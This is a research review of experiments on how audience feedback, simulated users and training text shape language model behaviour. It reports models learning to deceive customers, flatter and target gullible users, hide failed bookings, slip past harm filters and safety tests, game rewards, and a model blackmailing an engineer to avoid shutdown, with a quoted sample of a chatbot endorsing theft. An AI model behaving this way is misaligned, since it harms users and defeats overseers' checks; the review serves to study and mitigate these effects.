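The most striking result was for Qwen's social media posts, where training with text feedback raised the share containing what El and Zou call disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Disinformation therefore rose by 188.6% in relative terms, for an excess win rate of 7.5 points. The contrast between the two figures looks less extreme if both are in percentage points, because disinformation rose by 3.1 points. Llama started with a higher rate, 7.78%, and the same training reduced it to 5.53% while still making its posts more popular.

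El and Zou's abstract pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. For elections, it reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback, but both increases in harm come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama with text feedback produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, so the pairing understates the first harm and overstates the second. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, but the abstract reports the 14.0% rise from Llama with text feedback. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

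"Disinformation" is also defined narrowly here, as introducing numbers or other quantitative claims that are not in the source. The probe catches a post that gives 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave 78, but it would also flag a correct figure drawn from the model's training data, and it would miss a false claim without any numbers. Human annotators checked 20 examples for each of the five probes and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though GPT-4o missed four of the ten examples of unsafe encouragement.

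Several of the increases are small enough to be chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rate in sales rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but that means about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9, and the trained model won almost no extra sales. If the messages before and after training count as independent random samples, only changes in social media disinformation exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. These are Qwen's increases and Llama's decrease under text feedback. El and Zou ran each probe three times, which measures how consistently GPT-4o labels messages but not how much the results would vary between training runs. Still, 18 of the 20 harm rates in the table went up, which would rarely happen by chance, although the comparisons overlap.

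The pattern weakened when El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism still rose in every case, by an average of 18% and 19%. But election disinformation showed no average change, unsafe encouragement fell slightly, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four cases. Yet the trained models won by more with this audience. In sales, the average gain from text feedback was 7.4 points, compared with 3.2 with the biographies. A model can therefore become much more popular without a matching increase in these harms.

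Unsupported numbers also cannot account for most of Qwen's popularity on social media. They appeared in 4.79% of posts. If all of those posts beat their rivals, when they would otherwise have won half the time, the win rate would rise by only 2.4 points, but the actual gain was 7.5. The rest could have come from livelier writing, for example, or from exaggeration that the probe does not cover.

### The check with human shoppers

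El and Zou tested whether people share the simulated customers' taste by asking 38 participants to compare pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, which is 6.2 points above an even split, compared with 5.9 points in simulation. El and Zou regard this similarity as strong evidence that results transfer to people. But allowing for sampling error, the excess among people could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 points. The range is probably wider still, because this calculation treats the 925 choices as independent when each person made about 24 of them.

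The check does not test whether deception increases sales. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresentation, so the 49 pitches probably included about one misleading example. People must have preferred the others for different reasons. The participants spent no money and never received a product, so they could not punish a seller for a false claim. El and Zou did not run a similar check on the campaign speeches or the social media posts.

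### Repeated training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, over repeated rounds of simulated feedback. In each round, the current version of the chatbot talked with simulated users, and another model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The rater was a copy of the original Llama model in three of the four settings and GPT-4o-mini in the other. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes well-rated answers more probable and badly rated ones less probable without needing two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with each new version until ratings stopped rising.

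The settings differed in how a bad answer could earn a good rating:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted approval for a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use, and rated the chatbot well if it gave approval.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see, and users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure about trying something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience, which raised their later ratings.
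- In political conversations, users rated agreement with their opinions highly.

The original chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot praised the plan, suggested keeping a close eye on the inventory, and wrote, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to discourage users from making the trip.

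The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that parts of this setup are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and people who try a harmful drug do not reliably have a good time. The experiment therefore shows what training does when users reward bad answers, but it does not estimate how many real users would do so.

A chatbot may learn to manipulate users even if few of them reward it for doing so. In another version of the therapy setting, some users gave gameable feedback, meaning ratings that the chatbot could raise by misleading or flattering them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each prompt included notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful habits while continuing to give the other 98%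 appropriate advice.

When the researchers replaced the word "gullible" in the notes with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the chatbot still learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the mention of gullibility had made it behave more cautiously. When both kinds of user started with identical notes and messages, the chatbot had to infer the difference from their replies and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

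The targeting helps separate the effect of feedback from the effect of training in general. The same model, trained by one method, became harmful to users who rewarded harm but stayed helpful to others. If training had damaged the model's safety habits for all users, both groups should have received worse advice.

GPT-4o-mini made most of the harm judgments in this study, and its standards were inconsistent. In milder cases such as overspending, it rated encouragement as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible. But the most serious examples, such as a chatbot telling a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, are clearly harmful.

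### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training, drawn from two public collections in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. They did not cover the situations in which harmful answers earned high ratings, so a model could learn from both the examples and the ratings without much conflict.

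The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini before each round of training to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tested four versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the blatant harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

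In the booking setting, filtering backfired. The filter could see the tool's error message, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. These answers earned good ratings and often passed the filter. An automated judge that catches 90% of bad answers can therefore prevent much less than 90% of the harm, because training reinforces the kinds of bad answer it misses.

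Standard safety tests also missed most of the problem. The researchers ran a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One sycophancy test measured whether the chatbot changed its answers to quiz questions when the user suggested an answer, and the other measured whether it praised an essay more when the user liked it. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and the version trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from it. This is probably because the test questions did not resemble messages from the users whom the chatbot had learned to target. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer relying on the tests would have overestimated how much the data helped.

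A developer could instead examine conversations like those used in training. GPT-4o-mini could detect the harm in therapy and political conversations, but it often missed the subtle steering in booking and advice conversations. Outside evaluators usually cannot do this check because they do not have the conversations.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Its training had not included any such reasoning. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

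### Separating the audience's effect from the training's

El and Zou compared their trained models only with the untrained originals. They did not train a control model on a harmless objective, or on messages picked at random from each pair. Some of the rise in harm could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the audience's preferences.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows why such a control matters. Its researchers built a customer-service test in which a company would benefit if its AI agent denied customers something they were owed, such as a refund to their card. The test first checks that the agent knows what the customer is owed, which separates lies from honest mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers used dialogues that another model had graded for deception to fine-tune two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one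 on dialogues selected for lying and the other on dialogues selected for honesty. When the agents were then told to follow company policy, the lies that still occurred succeeded 77% of the time in the first version and 76% in the second, up from 41% before training. Without the honesty version, the increase could have been mistaken for an effect of selecting for lying.

The same researchers also rewarded outcomes directly, which is closer to what a market does. Training on dialogues that ended in the company's favour barely changed the rate of lying, from 51% to 52%, while training on dialogues in which customers got what they were owed reduced it to 40%. This is some evidence against the idea that commercial rewards always produce dishonesty, but it does not contradict El and Zou, because the margin of error was about 8 points in either direction and most of the changes they found were under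 4 points. There were also few examples to learn from, since only 10% of the original model's dialogues had ended in the company's favour.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a better-controlled comparison and offer a more promising way to reduce the harm. They trained shopping assistants on simulated customers' ratings, varying only whether customers gave those ratings before or after learning how the purchase turned out. The assistant could see a full table of product features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their product lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

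When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, such as whether the television met their requirement, satisfaction and utility both rose. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results. In an online study, participants made better choices and were more satisfied with assistants trained on delayed ratings.

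The method works because it removes the benefit of creating false hopes. An immediate rating lets the assistant score well by changing what the customer expects, whereas a rating given after the outcome depends on a simulation that the assistant's claims cannot influence. Errors in the simulation do not give the assistant a reason to mislead, as long as they do not depend on what it told the customer.

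Delayed ratings would reveal a failed booking, and perhaps the consequences of advice to gamble. They would help less with political flattery, because the user may never see evidence that the chatbot should have disagreed. Many people who like a false post also never find out that it was false. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, propose training for longer-term measures, such as retention and trust, and adding further constraints against reward gaming. But retention is still a proxy, and a chatbot could raise it by making people dependent.

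### Larger models

Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, which is still small compared with the leading commercial systems. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, without changing their weights. Two AI agents bid for a client's contract, and each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the agents' claims. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote the instructions in its own prompt for later bids.

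When given explicit permission to deceive, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 12% to 56% after one such revision, and its bids contained more false claims. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round bids before any revision. Competition could therefore do little to make lying more frequent, but it could favour lies that won more contracts. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common, but a single revision is too short to establish that.

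Newer models also differ greatly in how they respond to the same incentive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* compares 18 models told to protect the company's money but not told to lie. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lied in fewer than 2% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that El and Zou trained, lied in nearly half. Results from that model may therefore be a poor guide to systems that start out more honest. However, these figures describe the models as released, and the original Llama in the study by Williams and colleagues also behaved well in most settings before it was trained on gameable ratings.

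### How well simulated audiences represent people

Language models can predict some average human responses very well. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of simulating people with language models, cites a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjusting for measurement error. But training requires a more accurate simulation than prediction does, because it searches for the text the simulated audience likes most and is therefore likely to find cases where that audience's taste differs from people's.

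In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant in conversations with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. In a study with 283 people, the copy trained with a model that merely role-played a user did about as well as the untrained assistant, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The copy trained with a model fine-tuned on messages from real chatbot users won 58.1%.

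Giving the role-playing model different personalities helped on an automated test, but not enough to close the gap. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference, although a larger fine-tuned model did help. These results suggest caution about using film characters as an audience, though the comparison is inexact because El and Zou's audience only had to choose between two paragraphs, while these simulated users had to keep up a realistic conversation over several turns.

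Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users poorly estimate an assistant's performance and hide differences between demographic groups. A simulation that misses such differences could also miss a small group that is easy to exploit.

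The audience's ability to check claims also matters. El and Zou's simulated shoppers saw the two pitches but could not look up the product, so a pitch with an invented feature could win votes at no risk. A real shopper might read the specifications, see a review or return the item. In the customer-service test with 18 models, simulated customers could look up the company's policy. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones. The models lied equally often to both groups, but they had not trained on the results. Training with suspicious customers might teach a model to be honest, or to tell lies that are harder to check.

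Researchers can also train models on the responses of real audiences. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Meta to rewrite advertisements so that more people would click on them. They built a reward model from past Facebook ads that differed only in their text, then trained the writing model to score well on it, penalizing it for long text and for drifting too far from the original model. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those with access to the new model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with an earlier model that imitated good ads.

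This test shows that training on an audience's past reactions can increase its future reactions, at least when advertisers choose which versions to run. The main measures were clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, so the test does not show whether accuracy suffered. It also covers only part of a feedback loop. The training data included ads that people had written before Meta released its AI writing tool, so the model learned largely from reactions to human work. The loop would be complete if Meta retrained the model on clicks from ads the model had written.

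El and Zou point to one market in which a simulated audience would be realistic. If people let AI assistants shop for them, a seller's model could train against the same kind of model that makes the purchase. The claims the seller's model learned to make would still depend on what the buyer's assistant can check, such as whether the assistant compares each pitch with the product's specifications or reads only the pitch.

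## Experiments on copied text and popular posts

Popular posts can also influence later models by becoming training text. Because this process is slow, researchers have tested parts of it in the laboratory. They have trained models on popular posts, passed text from one model to the next, retrained models on their own output, and given them documents about how AI behaves.

### Training on popular posts

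In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether popular posts make worse training data than ignored ones. They started with a million public posts on X from 2021 to 2023. Their "junk" set contained posts that were short (under 30 tokens, the word pieces that models read) and popular (over 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes). Their control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that had drawn no reaction. They further trained copies of four chatbots, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the next word in about 1.2 million tokens from one set or the other. They also trained every copy on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions.

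Across the four models, junk training led to worse reasoning, worse retrieval of facts from long texts and more compliance with harmful requests than control training did. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers also varied the share of junk in the training data, since a larger share should do more damage if junk is the cause.

| Test (Llama 3 8B) | Before training on posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
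|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding common words in a long text (RULER-CWE) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Harmful-request risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy score (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of junk posts rose, which is good evidence that something about the posts caused the decline. But models trained on 20% junk did almost as well as those trained on none. The training text for a commercial model probably contains a much smaller share of viral posts than that, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether viral posts harm commercial models.

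Training on the control posts also lowered the model's score on the science questions by five points and raised its psychopathy score, which comes from multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, from 2.2 to 39.7. Anyone who compared the junk-trained model only with the original would therefore blame popularity for damage that long, unpopular posts also cause. The personality scores are erratic in other ways. Training on half junk produced a lower psychopathy score than training on no junk, and the control posts reduced the narcissism score from 33.5 to 21.9.

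Because the junk posts were both short and popular, Xing and colleagues also selected on each property separately. Selecting on popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points between the junk and control versions on the science questions, compared with 10.0 for length alone. Length mattered more on the long-text tests (16.9 points against 13.7) and much more for harmful requests (28.6 against 6.4). Of these three tests, popularity mattered more only on the science questions, which test reasoning, although the abstract calls it the better indicator of brain rot. Because likes were not assigned at random, the effect of popularity may also reflect something else, such as the topic or the kind of account.

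GPT-4o-mini also sorted the posts by quality, separating sensational or superficial ones from better ones regardless of popularity. This captured something different from popularity, and the effects were generally smaller. Mixing in 20% of the better posts was enough to restore reasoning to the control level.

The junk-trained model often failed by skipping its reasoning, and 84% of its wrong answers on the science questions showed no working. Six rounds of feedback from GPT-4o-mini reduced this habit to roughly the original model's level, while the model's own critiques increased its error rate. Retraining on 50,000 instruction examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, narrowed the gap with the original model on the science questions only from 20 points to 17.3. On long-text tasks, the gap shrank from about 23 points to 9.

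The four models were small, although Xing and colleagues report that the effect also appears at larger scales. The study examined how popularity affects a later model's behaviour, but it did not test the full feedback loop because no audience reacted to what the retrained models wrote.

### Passing text from one model to the next

Text can also change as models copy it, even without an audience to please. Psychologists study this in people with transmission chains, in which each person retells what the last one said, as in the game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains with six language models. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts and had 50 steps. At each step, a new instance of the model received the previous instance's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it.

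Perez and colleagues were looking for the kind of attraction that Sperber and Claidière described in human culture. For each property of a text, such as its length, they fitted a straight line to its value at the start and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, running the chain repeatedly moves every text toward the value I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.25, a text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 550 after one chain and about 438 after a second, approaching 400. Even a very weak pull counts as an attractor under this broad definition, and the researchers found one in every combination of model, task and property.

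Toxicity had the strongest attractors. Rude or hostile language quickly fell to almost nothing, whatever the starting text. Rephrasing largely preserved how positive a text was, but the two freer instructions made texts more positive. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Attraction was strongest when the model had to continue a text and weakest when it had to rephrase one.

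A single step could be a poor guide to the whole chain. When told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but by the ninth step Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. Most developers rate and test single answers, so they could easily miss this kind of drift.

These chains had no likes, votes or sales. AI agents that read and reuse each other's posts could therefore become more alike, or more cheerful, without any reward. To attribute such a change to an audience, a researcher would have to show that the posts changed more, or in a different direction, than they would have through copying alone.

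Conversations between two copies of one model can drift a long way. In May 2025, Anthropic described an example in the system card (a report on a new model's tests) for its model Claude Opus 4. Its researchers connected two copies and gave them little instruction beyond a phrase such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or nearly blank messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

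Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had been given a specific and sometimes harmful task. Copies that could end the conversation usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began, so the drift depended partly on a set-up that kept them talking.

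In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer called this "some sort of feedback loop". That is a fair description of a single conversation, because each copy's warm reply goes into the other's next prompt. But the test did not separate the effect of warmth from the effect of repetition, and it left the model's weights unchanged. A later model may also drift less. According to *Section 5*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's welfare tests, Claude Mythos Preview showed less spiritual behaviour in 2026 than earlier models.

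### Retraining on a model's own output

When developers train new models on text from older models, the drift carries over into the new models' weights. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety over several generations of such training. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments showed models losing information about the original human text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies this progressive loss of information as the main cause of collapse.

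Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one post in a thousand mentions a particular bird, and the next model trains on a random sample of 1,000 posts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. If the new model then never writes about the bird, later models trained only on its output cannot recover that information.

The simplest remedy is to keep human text in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. This may not always be enough, since *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh human data.

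How much AI text it takes to reduce quality and diversity depends on the source of the data. Kovač and colleagues ran chains of 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia, using base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the accumulated text and added new human text in every round. On one set of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the added text. The losses grew as that share rose to an eighth and then a quarter, and levelled off at about half. The losses were much smaller on a set of tweets from US senators.

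To find out why, they ran 1,600 more chains on 800 clusters of similar texts. Models lost more when the human texts had a varied vocabulary and less when they were of high quality. Repeated training could also strengthen, weaken or reverse a political leaning, depending on the leaning of the human text. Even when a model trained on several sites at once, its output for one site depended mostly on the human text from that site. A large number of AI posts on one platform might therefore mostly harm how later models write in that platform's style.

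People choose which AI outputs to post online. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, and users share the one they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining a model on the chosen outputs shifts it toward what users prefer, as if its developer had trained it on users' ratings. A developer who retrains on posted outputs only to get more data could therefore optimise for popularity without intending to.

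Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the users change as well. In their model, the share p of one kind of output becomes

p′ = (1 − η) × r + η × p × H

in the next round. Here r is its share in a fixed set of real data, η is the fraction of training data that comes from the model, and H is how often users pick this kind of output relative to the average. Without real data (η = 1), this is the replicator equation. Users' tastes also move a fraction β of the way toward the model's latest output in each round.

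Wei and colleagues tried this with an image generator and simulated users. Each round, the generator made 10,000 small pictures in ten categories, the simulated users picked 5,000, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. With users who liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With users who liked cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of the training pictures were real, the ten categories stayed close to equal with both groups of users.

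This small experiment included the complete loop, but it is weak evidence that shifting tastes matter. The users initially preferred only aeroplanes, and β was only 0.01, so their original taste still carried 82% of the weight after 20 rounds. Selection by an almost fixed audience could have produced the same takeover.

The paper's proof does not cover the successful remedy either. It guarantees a single stable outcome if η is small enough, but with users as picky as those in this experiment, the formula requires fewer than one synthetic picture in ten billion, and the experiment used one in ten. Real data evidently helps far more than the proof guarantees. Even when half the pictures were synthetic, the four kinds that the researchers wanted to protect stayed at 6 to 8% each.

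### Text about how AI behaves

Popular writing about AI might make later models act like the AI it describes. In up to 96% of runs of a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reported.

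In the technical version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model acted on its own with tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar situation the model reverted to expectations about AI behavior learned from its original training text. Two findings fit this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's principles also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

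However, the success of a treatment does not show what caused the misbehaviour. Training on chats in which the model advised users about their ethical dilemmas, without any stories, reduced misbehaviour on similar tests from 22% to 3% or less. In October 2026 the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. The site also noted that later Claude models, which Anthropic says never blackmail in this test, may have been trained on text about it.

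To show that online text causes misbehaviour, researchers need to train a model without that text. *Alignment Pretraining* tested both removing and adding text. A filter that removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about unfriendly robots, reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. This is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter discarded about 9% of the training documents, including neutral and favourable ones, so the result cannot be attributed specifically to frightening stories.

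Adding documents about misbehaving AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised the rate of misaligned choices only on questions that matched the documents. On other questions the rate stayed at 40%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 6%. After further training as a chatbot, the model trained on the extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained without them, possibly because they made the bad behaviour easier for the later training to target. The documents about well-behaved AI still helped after this training. In one comparison, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model.

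Adding good examples only in the last 1% of the original training reduced the final rate to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. A developer can therefore counteract old web text fairly late in training, without much extra training. All these figures come from questions with two possible answers, which are much simpler than the situations an agent faces.

An earlier experiment tested whether a model would adopt behaviour from documents that discussed it without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents claiming either that Claude often games its rewards or that it never does. In the largest model, the first kind raised the rate of gaming from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second kind reduced it to 3.5%. One model, asked for a social media plan that would score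 well on predicted engagement, proposed clickbait titles and misleading previews.

The training data included a very large amount of text on one subject, 92 to 150 million tokens, and realistic chatbot training removed most of the effect. The worst behaviours, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's answers, returned to about zero. Smaller differences sometimes remained, including in how often a model told users what they wanted to hear about politics.

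Changing what a model believes about AI may also fail to change what it learns from rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents that presented gaming rewards as compatible with good behaviour. The aim was to stop models that learn to game their rewards from becoming misaligned in other ways. The model adopted the belief and defended it even in debate, but learning to game rewards still made it more misaligned in general. Putting the same message in the prompts during reward training prevented most of the harm.

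## Experiments with human audiences

A simulated audience is a useful substitute for people only if both reward roughly the same things. El and Zou's shoppers preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that check covered only one kind of text. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, made a broader comparison using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They asked eight language models to play the original poster and separately judge each reply in 3,016 pairs, each containing one successful and one unsuccessful reply.

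The models were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People might also struggle to predict how a stranger will react to a single argument, so not all of this error is specific to models. But the models' judgments matched one another considerably more closely than any model's matched the posters', which suggests that the models share preferences that differ from the posters'.

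Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models. People also favoured replies that added new material and sounded confident, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals, and more to signs of credibility, than people did. A system trained on a simulated audience would therefore probably learn some broad habits that work on people, such as writing at length and citing evidence, but its finer adjustments might work only on the simulated audience.

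### Selecting replies that change minds

Researchers can avoid this problem by training on people's own reactions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did so, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

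To make the models more persuasive, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations with people to predict, partway through a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. In later experiments, this reward model picked the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. This method, called best-of-n sampling, did not change the persuading model's weights.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, and they compared eight sets of instructions. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

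| Change | Effect on persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 points |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | 62% instead of 78% for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 points |
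| Ten times more computing power in the original training | +1.59 | Higher in larger models that had the same later training |
| Instructions to make up information (Llama 405B) | −0.73, could be chance | −2.51 points |

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters moved opinions by about 6 points without the reward model and about 9 with it, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. That fits the simple model of selection, in which the gain is proportional to how much the replies vary. Tailoring arguments to the individual added just 0.43 points.

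Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Imitation was an exception, improving accuracy without a clear gain in persuasion. It is the closest counterpart in experiments with people to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, and the result shows that training on successful conversations does not always make a model less truthful. Accuracy may have improved because some of the conversations the Llama models imitated came from GPT-4o, a stronger model.

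The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better than false claims did, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. The most likely explanation is that people respond to a large quantity of apparent evidence, and that a model gets more of it wrong when it produces more.

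The reward-model experiment completed one cycle of a feedback loop. People's reactions to AI conversations determined which replies later participants saw, and those replies changed their opinions more. But the researchers built this loop deliberately, and it used before-and-after opinion ratings, which platforms do not normally collect. The two GPT-4o releases were versions of a real product, but how the newer one was trained is not public, so comparing them cannot show whether users' ratings made it more persuasive.

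### Persuasion outside the survey

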